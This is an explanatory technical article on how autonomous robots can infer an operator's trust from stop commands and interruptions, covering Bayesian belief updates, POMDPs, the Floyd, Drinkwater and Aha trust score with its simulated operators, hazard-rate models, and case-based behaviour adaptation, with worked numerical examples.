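# Modelling human operator interruptions of autonomous robots and their effect on trust and behaviour

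## Operator interruptions, trust and what a robot can observe

An autonomous robot carries out tasks without a person steering every movement. Most such robots still work under an operator, who assigns their tasks and can stop them when they take too long, fail or act unsafely. Researchers in human-robot interaction model these interruptions as random events because nobody can predict exactly when they will happen. A robot can use the interruptions to estimate how much the operator trusts it, and can then adjust its behaviour.

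An operator may stop a self-driving vehicle halfway across a town and give it another command. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha put a wheeled vehicle of this kind in a simulated town with roads, houses, traffic cones and people in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (2014). Such a vehicle can log its speed, the time since departure, any collision, and when the stop command arrived, but not the operator's reason for stopping it or trust in it. One operator may judge the drive by how quickly it ends and another by the vehicle's distance from obstacles, so a fast drive close to the kerb can please one and alarm the other. Floyd and colleagues point out that without direct feedback, the robot will not know why its behaviour is untrustworthy or precisely how to change it.

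### Ways of stepping in

An interruption is any act by which the operator stops or overrides what the robot is doing on its own. Floyd and colleagues use the word slightly more narrowly, for an order to stop followed by a new command. The wider sense also covers milder acts, such as giving the robot a new destination but letting it drive there itself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had people supervise a simulated tracked robot that explored tunnels autonomously. The operators could interrupt it with an emergency stop or by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to next.

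A takeover is an interruption after which the operator does the task or drives the robot by hand. A warning is weaker, since the operator signals displeasure but leaves the robot running. Some measures of trust count both warnings and takeovers. In an assistance request, the robot itself decides to hand a task to the operator before any interruption occurs.

Operators usually intend an interruption to have only a limited effect. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes intervention as a change to the situation at hand, such as the course of a car, that isn't intended to alter the system's lasting characteristics. But the robots in the trust literature do change lastingly, because they learn from the interruption and apply it to later tasks, so an operator who only wanted to end one drive may find that later drives are slower.

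### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the robot when failure is possible. An observer has to infer trust, but can directly see reliance, which is the corresponding behaviour of letting the robot carry on.

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which robotics papers still cite, defines trust as an attitude that may lead to an intention to rely and then, if circumstances permit, to the act of relying. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a standard definition from organisational psychology, describing trust as a willingness to rely on a party over whom one has no control. This definition fits the operator awkwardly,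 because someone with a stop button does have control and so renews the decision to rely at every moment of the drive.

People can trust a robot less than its abilities warrant, which is called under-trust. In experiments reported in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm cleared a table of plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot could handle all of them, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. Lee and See give an example of over-trust from the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

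Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's reliability. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing task, the team earns 3 points if the robot clears the glass, loses 9 if the robot drops it, and gets nothing if the person steps in and moves it. If p is the robot's chance of success, letting it try earns 3p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. A person with well-calibrated trust lets the robot take the glass if it succeeds nine times in ten, but correctly steps in if it succeeds only six times in ten. Dropping a bottle loses no points, so even a distrustful person has no reason to stop the robot from taking one. Whether a person interrupts therefore depends on the stakes as well as on trust.

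### The inverse trust estimate

An inverse trust estimate is a robot's own estimate of how much its operator trusts it. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, compute one from the record of commands, raising it when the robot completes a task and lowering it when a task fails or is interrupted. The estimate indicates whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the robot last changed its behaviour, but they do not claim that it measures the level of trust.

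Asking operators directly how much they trust the robot is not always practical. Researchers use trust questionnaires in experiments, but an operator in a military operation may be too busy to answer one. In a search and rescue mission that lasts several days, the next chance to ask may come long after the robot needs the answer.

Vinanzi and colleagues call a robot's trust in its human partner artificial trust, and a robot's estimate of another's trust in it natural trust. For example, *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators* (Petousakis, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2024) scores the operator of a remotely driven robot by head angle, navigational intent and driving error.

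### From one stop to a belief

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds. Suppose that an operator with low trust in the vehicle stops 60 per cent of its fast drives through town, and an operator with high trust stops 10 per cent. In symbols, P(stop | low) = 0.6 and P(stop | high) = 0.1. These figures run from trust to stops. The robot needs to go from a stop back to trust, and Bayes' rule supplies the step:

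P(low | stop) = P(stop | low) × P(low) / P(stop)

P(low) is the prior, the probability of low trust before the stop. It is 0.5 if the robot starts with no information about the operator's trust. P(stop) is the overall probability of a stop, summed over both levels of trust: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. One stop therefore raises the probability of low trust from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.35, or about 0.86.

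Trust here is a hidden state, which means the robot cannot observe it, but it affects what the robot does observe. The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible values of a hidden state. Before the stop, the belief was 0.5 for low trust and 0.5 for high trust; afterwards it is 0.86 for low and 0.14 for high.

The direction of the change depends entirely on the two assumed figures, and swapping 0.6 and 0.1 would make the same stop evidence of high trust. Most trust models assume that distrustful people interrupt more, but *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found strong evidence against hypotheses of that kind, perhaps because people hold a competent robot to a stricter standard.

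### Choosing what to do next

The robot still needs a way to choose driving actions based on its belief. Much of the literature uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models decisions when part of the state is hidden. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, define a POMDP by seven components and point out that hidden states suit human cognition, which researchers often cannot measure directly. The table gives the components for the vehicle, with invented numbers.

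| Component | General meaning | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations that are possible | The operator's trust is low or high |
| Actions | What the robot can do | Drive fast or drive slowly |
| Observations | What the robot can register | A stop or no stop |
| Transition model | Probability of the next state, given the present state and the action | A slow drive turns low trust into high with probability 0.2; high trust stays high |
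| Observation model | Probability of each observation, given the state (and, in many versions, the action) | Fast drives: a stop with probability 0.6 under low trust, 0.1 under high. Slow drives: never a stop |
| Reward | The value of each outcome | 10 for a finished fast drive, −5 for an interrupted one, 4 for a slow drive |
| Discount factor | How much a later reward counts now | 0.9 for each drive of delay |

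After every action the robot updates its belief in two steps. It first applies the transition model, to allow for the change in trust that the drive may have caused. Then it applies Bayes' rule to whatever it observed. With b(s) for the old belief in state s, a for the action and o for the observation, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = E(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

where T is the transition model, E the observation model, and the sum runs over all the old states s. The divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one.

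A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. A simple one picks the action with the higher expected reward on the next drive. At a belief of 0.5, the chance of a stop on a fast drive is 0.35, so driving fast has an expected reward of 10 × 0.65 − 5 × 0.35 = 4.75 points, compared with 4 for driving slowly. The robot drives fast and the operator stops it. If we assume for simplicity that this drive doesn't change the operator's trust, the robot's belief in low trust rises to 0.86. The expected reward of another fast drive is then about 2.1, so the robot switches to slow.

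Slow drives never end in a stop under either kind of trust, so completing one gives the robot no evidence about the operator's trust. The belief changes only through the transition model, falling from 0.86 to about 0.69 (0.86 × 0.8) after one slow drive and 0.55 after two. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so the third drive is fast again. The robot resumes its old behaviour because of the 0.2 its designer wrote into the model, without any new information about the operator. It therefore matters whether such numbers come from data or from a guess. Chen and colleagues fitted theirs to the answers of 222 people recruited online.

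The simple policy plans only one drive ahead. A full solution of a POMDP maximises the discounted sum of rewards over all later drives, so it accounts for how driving slowly now may make the operator more patient later. It can also use more detailed observations than whether the operator stopped the robot. The model in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) includes the incident the robot met, whether the robot handled it successfully, and whether the operator took over.

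### Why operators interrupt

Operators often stop a robot because they have little trust in it, which is the cause assumed so far. That low trust often results from poor performance, such as the robot being late, getting stuck or hitting something. The best-known simulated operators interrupt for these reasons.

Perceived risk can lead an operator to stop a robot before anything has gone wrong, as with the wine glass. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, found that people wanted less involvement in watering plants and fetching the mail. Among participants who stressed that these tasks were low-stakes, over 90 per cent gave their top ranking to either a fully autonomous robot or one they had programmed themselves. The same people might well want to supervise a robot more closely when it uses a stove.

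Operators sometimes interrupt a robot that has done nothing wrong because their goal has changed. Floyd and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but have their robot assume that it is rare. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people supervising programs that browse and shop for them, suggests some caution about that assumption. Participants often did not state preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the program go against them. Web browsing differs from operating a vehicle in a town, but people can give a robot incomplete instructions just as easily.

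Other causes of interruptions lie with the operator. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the influences on reliance that researchers can mistake for trust. A busy operator may call the robot back because nobody has time to watch it. People may also do a task by hand when their confidence in their own skill exceeds their trust in the machine, a hypothesis that Williams and colleagues trace to work from 1994. But in a signal detection task, participants relied on the system even though they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Operators also make mistakes. Jiang and colleagues cite a comparison of human-robot search teams with fully autonomous ones, in which some interventions helped and others were unnecessary or harmful.

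A robot that receives only the stop command cannot tell these causes apart, and Bayes' rule shows why. For any two causes A and B,

P(A | stop) / P(B | stop) = [P(stop | A) / P(stop | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If an operator who is unhappy with the driving and an operator with a new errand are equally likely to press the button, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the odds after the stop are the same as the odds before it. A designer who assumes that bad driving is nine times as common as a new errand will still have odds of nine to one after the stop, whether or not the assumption was true. Even a hundred stops would only show how often the operator interrupts, and any mixture of causes that adds up to that rate would fit them equally well.

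The rest of the log can help narrow down why the operator stopped the vehicle. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) builds on earlier findings that the timing of an intervention shows when the robot's behaviour became undesirable to the person watching. A stop one second after the vehicle scrapes a barrier is far better explained by bad driving than by a new errand. But it is explained equally well by the operator misreading a harmless bump, in which case a wider margin around obstacles would only make the vehicle slower.

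## Simulation: an operator who interrupts for lateness, failure or collision

In a simulation, the cause of a stop is known because the designer decides what makes the operator step in. In 2014, Floyd and colleagues wrote a scripted operator for their vehicle in the simulated town. This program stands in for the person and interrupts with fixed probabilities.

### Three triggers

The vehicle has to drive from a start point to a goal. Three kinds of event, called triggers, can lead the scripted operator to interrupt:

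- Lateness: the operator expects the drive to take no more than 15 seconds. If the vehicle has not arrived by then, the operator interrupts with probability pα.
- Failure: if the vehicle gets stuck or fails in some other way, the operator always interrupts.
- Collision: if the vehicle hits an obstacle, the operator interrupts with probability pγ.

After each drive, whether it ended in arrival, failure or a stop, the simulator puts the vehicle back at the start and the operator repeats the command. The vehicle's movements are partly random, so with the same settings it can scrape something on one drive and not on the next.

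Floyd and colleagues ran the program with three profiles.

| Profile | pα (after 15 seconds) | pγ (after a collision) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 95% | 5% |
| Safety-focused | 5% | 95% |
| Balanced | 95% | 95% |

The time limit is the same in all three profiles. The speed-focused operator is more likely than the others to stop the vehicle once the limit has passed, but does not stop it any sooner. The small probabilities mean that each profile occasionally interrupts for a reason outside its focus. For example, the safety-focused operator still stops about one late drive in 20.

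These probabilities are part of the scripted operator, and the robot has no access to them or to the 15-second limit. It receives commands and registers whether each one ended in completion, failure or an interruption. Floyd and colleagues stress that their robot has no explicit model of the user's reasoning. The same robot program therefore has to work for all three operator profiles without information about which one is in charge.

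The script also leaves out most of the other reasons people interrupt a robot, such as changing their goal, getting busy or misreading a harmless bump. The robot's assumption that a stop means bad performance is therefore true by design. The script has no level of trust that can rise or fall, so a collision is as likely to end in a stop on the fiftieth drive as on the first. The simulation can test whether a robot finds behaviour that the script does not interrupt, but not whether the robot's estimate follows a person's trust.

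People respond to some of the events that trigger interruptions in the script. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in when the robot stopped or made no progress, while experts gave it more time and intervened when it failed or explored inefficiently. One participant's rule was to give the robot a while to sort out a problem before acting. But some novices began to intervene for efficiency during the study, whereas the script's probabilities stay fixed. Participants also took cues from surroundings such as walls, narrow passages and dead ends, for which the script has no trigger.

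Lateness and collisions are suitable triggers for interruption when a robot drives from one place to another, but other tasks need other triggers. *Incorporating Transparency During Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation* (Floyd and Aha, 2016) drew on earlier simulations of a patrol task with one operator focused on speed and another focused on detection.

A function I(H) can describe all such scripts. It gives the probability that an interruption begins after the history H, meaning everything that has happened so far. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) takes this function from Orseau and Armstrong and applies it to unmanned aircraft whose navigation program a remote pilot or an onboard safety system can temporarily override. For the scripted operator, I(H) equals pα when the clock passes 15 seconds,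 pγ at a collision, 1 at a failure, and 0 at all other times. Because H can include earlier drives, I(H) could also describe an operator who loses patience after a third collision.

An interruption isn't always evidence about the robot, though. In their main tests, Conrad and colleagues start the override at a preset time step, however well the aircraft is flying. The aircraft has to recover from this disturbance, but counting it in a trust estimate would only add noise.

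### The trust score

Floyd and colleagues turn the outcomes of the commands into a single number:

Trust score = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is +1 if the robot completed command i, and −1 if the command failed or the operator interrupted it. The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The sum covers the commands since the robot last changed its behaviour, so the score restarts from zero after each change. With all weights at 1, four completed drives and one interrupted drive give a score of +3.

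The score modifies an earlier measure by Kaniarasu and colleagues, which counted the operator's warnings and takeovers but had no term for behaviour that increases trust. The +1 for a completed command adds that term.

The two 2014 papers define the score slightly differently. The formula above comes from the case-based paper. In the paper on inverse trust estimation, Floyd and colleagues count only interruptions against the robot. The difference has no effect in their simulations, because the scripted operator interrupts after every failure. But if a human operator looked away while the vehicle got stuck and didn't interrupt, the case-based score would drop by one, while the other formula doesn't assign a value to that case. Neither formula subtracts anything for a collision that the operator doesn't interrupt, so when the operator has stopped paying attention, the score rises with every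 arrival, even if the vehicle has hit traffic cones.

The robot treats its current behaviour as trustworthy and keeps it once the score reaches +5. If the score falls to −5, it treats the behaviour as untrustworthy and searches for another, as the next section describes. Between these thresholds, it continues with the same behaviour and waits for more evidence. Floyd and colleagues chose these values to tolerate some fluctuation while still reaching a decision quickly, in as few as five commands.

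### The chance of reaching +5 first

The following calculation estimates how reliable this rule is. It is not from Floyd and colleagues, but it uses only their definitions. It assumes that all the weights are 1 and that the operator interrupts each command with the same probability q, regardless of earlier commands. A failed command counts as an interrupted one, so q includes failures. This is a reasonable description of their simulation as long as the robot's behaviour stays the same, because the scripted operator has no memory and the vehicle returns to the start each time. The score then rises by one with probability 1 − q and falls by one with probability q.

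Take any sequence of commands that reaches +5 without touching −5. If it contains k interruptions, it must contain k + 5 completions, so its probability is

q^k × (1 − q)^(k+5)

Now replace each completion with an interruption and each interruption with a completion. The new sequence reaches −5 without touching +5, and its probability is

q^(k+5) × (1 − q)^k

Dividing one by the other gives ((1 − q)/q)^5. The number k has cancelled out, so the ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences and therefore for the two totals. The score is certain to reach one of the thresholds eventually, which means that the two totals add up to one. Hence

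P(+5 before −5) = 1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))^5)

This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until they are five coins ahead or five behind. The two results are equally likely at q = 0.5. The robot accepts its behaviour about 99 per cent of the time at q = 0.3, 88 per cent at q = 0.4, and 12 per cent at q = 0.6.

So the rule tests whether the operator interrupts less than half the time. It is reliable when q is far from 0.5. A vehicle that is always late but never hits anything or gets stuck has q = 0.95 with the speed-focused operator, and its chance of reaching +5 first is less than one in a million. With the safety-focused operator, the same vehicle has q = 0.05 and is almost certain to pass, after five or six commands on average. Near q = 0.5, the decision is nearly random and takes about 25 commands.

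Moving the thresholds to +10 and −10 would make the test sharper, but it would still divide behaviours at an interruption rate of 50 per cent, so a behaviour that the operator stops 35 per cent of the time would pass even more often than before.

### A fast route and a careful route

In an invented example, a vehicle can take one of two routes. The fast route makes it late on 10 per cent of drives and leads to a collision on 30 per cent. The careful route makes it late on 60 per cent and leads to a collision on 2 per cent. The vehicle never gets stuck on either. Lateness and collisions are independent in this example, although in practice a collision would often cause a delay.

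With the balanced operator, lateness ends 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 of the fast drives in a stop, and collisions end 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. A drive escapes both with probability (1 − 0.095) × (1 − 0.285) = 0.647, so q is about 0.35. In general, for a route with lateness probability L and collision probability C,

q = 1 − (1 − L × pα) × (1 − C × pγ)

The table gives q for each profile and route, along with the chance that the score reaches +5 first.

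| Profile | Fast route: q | Fast route judged trustworthy | Careful route: q | Careful route judged trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 0.11 | over 99.9% | 0.57 | 19% |
| Safety-focused | 0.29 | 99% | 0.05 | over 99.9% |
| Balanced | 0.35 | 95% | 0.58 | 17% |

The balanced operator interrupts for 95 per cent of collisions, and the fast route has a collision on nearly one drive in three. The robot will still judge that route trustworthy about 95 times in 100, because nearly two thirds of the drives on it end without an interruption, and each of those offsets one interruption in the score. An interruption counts the same whether it followed a late arrival or a collision with a pedestrian.

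In the safety-focused operator's row, the fast route passes with a probability of 99 per cent, even though this operator would almost never interrupt the careful route. A robot that tries the fast route first will therefore almost certainly keep it, and will go on provoking a stop on 29 per cent of its drives, because the thresholds are applied to each behaviour separately, without comparing them. The robot in the 2014 simulations started each trial with randomly chosen settings and ended it at the first behaviour to reach +5, so its starting point could influence which behaviour it settled on.

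The weights could correct for this in principle. Floyd and colleagues suggest that an interruption for slow driving would probably weigh less than one after the robot had injured somebody. Suppose completed drives count for a third of a point and interruptions for a full point. With the balanced operator, the score on the fast route then falls by 0.14 per command on average instead of rising by 0.29, so the robot will usually reject that route. But it will also reject the careful route, because the operator stops more than half of those drives. To make the careful route's score rise on average, the designer would also have to cut the weight of a stop for lateness to about a fifth of a point.

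Unequal weights require information that the plain score doesn't need. The robot has to infer which trigger caused the stop before it can choose a weight, and if a drive is late and also includes a scrape, either could be the cause. The designer also has to decide how bad a collision is compared with a delay. The balanced operator's probabilities don't help with this because they measure only how readily the operator presses the button, which is the same for collisions and delays.

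### Choosing a route when the probabilities are known

If the robot did have pα and pγ, and had data from experience on how often each route leads to lateness and collisions, it could skip the trial period, calculate q for both routes and take the one with the lower value. It would take the fast route for the speed-focused operator (0.11 against 0.57), the careful route for the safety-focused operator (0.05 against 0.29) and the fast route for the balanced operator (0.35 against 0.58). Even if the balanced operator stopped the vehicle after every collision, the fast route would still have fewer interruptions (0.37 against 0.58), because the careful route is late so often.

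Choosing the route with the fewest interruptions is therefore not the same as choosing the better route. One remedy is to give collisions a cost of their own. Let an interruption cost 1 and a collision cost c, whether or not the operator reacts to it. For the balanced operator the expected costs are

Fast route: 0.353 + 0.30c

Careful route: 0.578 + 0.02c

The two are equal at c = 0.8. If a collision is worse than about four fifths of an interruption, the robot should take the careful route, even though it will be stopped more often. Most vehicle owners would say a collision is worse than that.

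A robot that knew the three profiles, but not which one its operator fits, could average over them. If all three are equally likely, the chance of an interruption is 0.25 on the fast route and 0.40 on the careful one, so the robot would begin with the fast route. After each drive, it could update its belief about the operator's profile by Bayes' rule, as in the planning theory discussed later.

### From a deadline to a hazard rate

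The lateness trigger is crude. If the scripted operator decides only once, at 15 seconds, a vehicle that would arrive at 16 seconds is as likely to be stopped as one that would need 45, and an operator who does not interrupt then will not interrupt for lateness later. Repeating the decision every second would change the model considerably, because a 5 per cent chance of interruption each second amounts to a 64 per cent chance over 20 seconds.

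A hazard rate describes the operator's patience more naturally. In its simplest form, it is the probability h(t) that the operator interrupts during second t, given that no interruption has happened before. To get through a whole drive of T seconds, the vehicle has to get through each second in turn, so

P(interruption within T seconds) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Suppose an invented operator's hazard of interrupting is 0.002 per second while all is well and 0.10 per second after the fifteenth second. The probability of an interruption is then 3 per cent for a drive of 14 seconds, 13 per cent for 16 seconds, 66 per cent for 25 seconds and 96 per cent for 45 seconds. The speed-focused script would give 95 per cent for each of the last three drives.

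Collisions can be modelled in the same way, by raising the hazard to 0.30 for the three seconds after a collision. A 14-second drive with one collision then has a 66 per cent chance of an interruption. The original script is the extreme case, in which all of pγ is concentrated at a single instant.

The small hazard of 0.002 can represent new errands and other causes unrelated to the driving, which the three triggers leave out. If the collision adds 0.298 to this baseline, for a total of 0.30, it causes about 99 per cent of stops in those three seconds. A stop during an uneventful stretch before the deadline is probably unrelated to the driving, so a robot with these figures would have no reason to change how it drives.

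It can also choose between routes more finely. If a fast route takes 14 seconds and has a 30 per cent chance of a collision, it has a 22 per cent chance of an interruption. A careful route with no collisions has a 21 per cent chance of an interruption if it takes 17 seconds and a 43 per cent chance if it takes 20, so with this operator it is worth taking only when the delay is short. The script, with its single deadline, would treat both versions of the careful route alike.

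Time can also be continuous. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) uses a rate λ, in events per second, that is higher in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. If the rate is constant, the probability of getting through T seconds without an event is exp(−λT). If it varies, the integral of the rate over those T seconds replaces λT.

### Where the hazard could come from

The numbers in these examples are as invented as the script's 95 and 5 per cent, but researchers can fit a hazard rate to records of when people act. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) does this for the moment at which a person rates their trust in a robot that is picking up and stowing objects. It uses the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for the timing of events:

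λ(t) = λ₀ × exp(β × x + γ × y(t))

The baseline λ₀ is the rate when the other terms are zero. The quantity x stays fixed during the task, while y(t) changes, and the coefficients β and γ determine how strongly x and y(t), respectively, raise or lower the rate. For the vehicle, x might be the operator's experience and y(t) the number of seconds past the deadline. The 2024 model keeps the baseline constant because the progress of the robot's grasp already accounts for the effect of time.

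*CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) learned a hazard from recordings of a wheeled robot driving off-road, in which people took over before the robot came to harm. For each of the next eight half-second intervals, the model estimates the probability that continuing becomes unsafe in a human's judgement, given that it has not done so earlier. It then combines the eight values with the same product formula as above. Kang and Seo used only takeovers prompted by danger to the robot, so their hazard has no equivalent of the lateness trigger.

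Kang and Seo also found that the moment of takeover is a poor prediction target. People typically see trouble coming but step in only when failure is close, so three annotators reviewed the video and marked when it had first become unsafe to keep driving. Trained on those earlier moments, the alarm detected 85 of 142 events at five new sites, at a target rate of ten false alarms per hour. The same model trained on the takeovers detected 34. The scripted operator reacts to a trigger without any lag, but a robot that attributes a real operator's stop to whatever happened in the last second may identify the wrong cause.

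Their alarm accumulates evidence up to a threshold, as the trust score does, but it never falls below zero. Safe driving can therefore cancel earlier signs of danger but cannot build up credit against later ones. The trust score has no such floor, and the robot stops testing a behaviour once the score reaches +5. If the robot instead kept a count that rose by one with each interruption, fell by one with each completed drive and never went below zero, the balanced operator would bring that count to five on the fast route after about 130 drives on average. The robot would then reconsider a route that the original rule nearly always accepts for good.

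## Simulation: how the robot changes its behaviour after interruptions

When the trust score falls to −5, the robot in the 2014 simulations switches to another behaviour. A stop command contains no hint about what to change, so the robot has to search. Floyd and colleagues first had it start every search from scratch, then gave it a memory of earlier searches.

### Behaviour as a list of settings

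They write a behaviour as a tuple, an ordered list with one value for each setting that the robot can change:

B = ⟨c₁, c₂, …, cₘ⟩

A setting may be a number, a choice between two path-planning algorithms, or the map the robot uses. The simulated vehicle has two numerical settings. Its speed ranges from 0.5 to 10 metres per second in steps of 0.5. Its obstacle padding, the distance it tries to keep from obstacles, ranges from 0.1 to 2.0 metres in steps of 0.1. The 20 speeds and 20 paddings give 400 possible behaviours. For example, ⟨6.0, 1.2⟩ means driving at 6 metres per second and trying to stay 1.2 metres from obstacles.

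### Searching by random walk

When a behaviour reaches −5, the robot stores it with the time t it took to get there. Floyd and colleagues assume that a behaviour that lasted longer is less untrustworthy, since the robot was probably doing something right. The robot therefore goes back to the rejected behaviour that lasted longest. From there it takes a random walk to a behaviour it hasn't tried yet, making as few changes as possible.

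The time the score takes to fall to −5 gives some indication of how often the operator stops the robot. If the operator stops 95 per cent of drives, it takes five or six commands on average. If the operator stops 60 per cent, the score does not always fall that far, but when it does, it takes about 19 commands on average.

Suppose the speed-focused operator is in charge and the robot starts at ⟨2.0, 1.0⟩. Every drive is late and the operator stops the first five, so the robot stores this behaviour with a time of five commands. The nearest untried behaviours are one step away, at a speed of 1.5 or 2.5 or a padding of 0.9 or 1.1. The robot happens to pick a padding of 1.1. The drives are just as late, but the operator lets one finish, as happens with one late drive in 20, so the score takes seven commands to reach −5.

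The robot now searches from ⟨2.0, 1.1⟩ and steps in the right direction, to ⟨2.5, 1.1⟩, but the operator stops five drives in a row. Because seven is more than five, the robot returns to ⟨2.0, 1.1⟩. A single lucky drive has made it search around this behaviour, which is no better than its neighbours, and its next step may be down to 1.5 metres per second.

### Reusing earlier searches

Case-based reasoning is a method of solving a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Floyd and colleagues treat the list of rejected behaviours as the problem and the behaviour that finally passed as the solution. A stored case is

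C = ⟨E_past, B_final⟩

where E_past holds every behaviour the robot rejected in that search, each with its time, and B_final is the behaviour that reached +5. The case doesn't record which operator was in charge. The robot can recognise a familiar situation only by which behaviours failed and how quickly.

After each rejection, the robot looks through its cases as follows:

1. It skips any case whose final behaviour it has already rejected in the current search.
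2. For each remaining case, it pairs every behaviour rejected in the current search with the most similar one in the case's list. The similarity of two behaviours is the average similarity of their settings, and the robot ignores pairs that do not exceed 0.95.
3. It measures how similar the times are within each remaining pair and averages the results. It then adopts the final behaviour of the case with the highest average.

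The robot falls back on the random walk if it has no cases, if it has already rejected all their final behaviours, or if no case has a rejected behaviour close enough to count. When a trial ends, the robot adds a new case if it used the random walk, but not if stored cases were enough to find a trustworthy behaviour.

The threshold of 0.95 is strict. The designer can choose how to measure similarity for each setting, and a natural choice is one minus the difference divided by the full range. With this measure, behaviours one step apart in one setting have a similarity of 0.974 and behaviours two steps apart have 0.947, so only identical or neighbouring behaviours can match.

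Suppose the robot has stored a case in which ⟨2.0, 1.0⟩ failed after five commands and ⟨6.0, 1.2⟩ eventually passed. In a new trial, it starts at ⟨2.0, 1.1⟩, which also fails after five commands. Because the two failed behaviours are neighbours and took equally long to fail, the robot switches straight to ⟨6.0, 1.2⟩. The vehicle arrives on time, and the search ends with this second behaviour.

The comparison's weakness is that the average does not reflect how many pairs it covers. A case that shares one rejected behaviour with the current search, with exactly the same time, ranks above a case that shares six with slightly different times. Chance affects the times, so a single match is weak evidence, and a wrong suggestion leads to at least five more stopped or failed drives for the operator.

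### Results for the three operators

Floyd and colleagues ran 500 trials for each operator in eBotworks, a simulator for unmanned vehicles. The random walk and the case-based search led to similar final behaviours, but the number of behaviours the robot tried before reaching them differed greatly.

| Operator | Accepted speeds (m/s) | Accepted paddings (m) | Trials where the first behaviour passed | Mean behaviours tried, random walk | Mean behaviours tried, with cases |
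|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 3.5 to 10.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 64% | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | 0.5 to 10.0 | 0.4 to 1.9 | 76% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | 3.5 to 10.0 | 0.4 to 1.9 | 47% | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Chosen at random | – | – | – | 14.6 | 1.6 |

The percentages in the fourth column come from the random-walk trials. All four reductions in the number of behaviours tried were statistically significant.

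The accepted ranges match the preferences each operator was given. The speed-focused operator rules out slow driving, the safety-focused operator rules out small paddings, and the balanced operator rules out both. However, the speed-focused and balanced operators never accepted a padding of 0.9 metres, although they accepted both 0.8 and 1.0. Floyd and colleagues traced this to a narrow gap between two objects on the way to the goal. With a padding of 0.9, the planner still sends the vehicle through the gap, but the vehicle has to slow down so much that it exceeds the 15-second limit. With 0.8, it has enough room to drive through easily. With 1.0, the planner no longer treats the gap as passable, so the vehicle takes a slightly longer route that is much easier to drive.

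The safety-focused operator rarely stops a late vehicle, so it accepted a padding of 0.9. No operator accepted a padding of 2.0, because it left no route to the goal. At a padding of 0.4, the safety-focused operator accepted speeds below 5.5 or above 8.5, but not those in between.

Even a designer who knew exactly what the speed-focused operator wanted would probably not have predicted the trouble at 0.9. The best argument for a trial-and-error method is that it can find such exceptions. However, this exception is specific to this map. The bad value could be 0.6 or 1.3 on a street with a different gap, and every trial in the simulation used the same start and goal.

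### Why the random walk takes so long

The means in the table combine trials that ended with the first behaviour and trials that went on much longer. With the speed-focused operator, 64 per cent of trials ended with the first behaviour. Since the overall mean is 20.3, the other 36 per cent must have averaged about 55 behaviours. The same calculation gives about 50 for the balanced operator and 8 or 9 for the safety-focused one.

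The robot needs at least five stopped or failed drives to reject a behaviour. A search through 55 behaviours therefore takes about 270 such drives, which is more than an hour of unsatisfactory driving if the operator stops each one at the 15-second limit. In the longest search, the robot tried 126 behaviours. Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that a person would be unlikely to keep using the robot for so long. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha warn in *Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2015) that a team may leave an untrusted robot unused even when its abilities would reduce risk.

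The ranking by time helps little in these long searches. The six speeds below 3.5 metres per second, with 20 paddings each, make 120 slow behaviours. If all of them are late on every drive, the speed-focused operator stops each of them 95 per cent of the time, and which one lasts longest is a matter of chance. The robot then moves among them until it happens to leave the region. If the robot measures t by the clock instead of counting commands, the ranking even favours slower driving, because the occasional late drive that the operator lets finish takes longer when the vehicle is slower.

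### How much the stored cases add

The reduction from 20.3 behaviours to 1.6 gives less support for case-based reasoning than it appears to, because the random walk is a weak baseline. Consider a robot with no memory or ranking that responds to each rejection by drawing a completely new speed and padding at random. The randomly drawn first behaviour passed in 64 per cent of trials with the speed-focused operator, so this robot would need 1/0.64 draws on average, or about 1.6. It would need about 1.3 with the safety-focused operator, 2.1 with the balanced one, and 1.7 if the simulator chose the operator at random for each trial.

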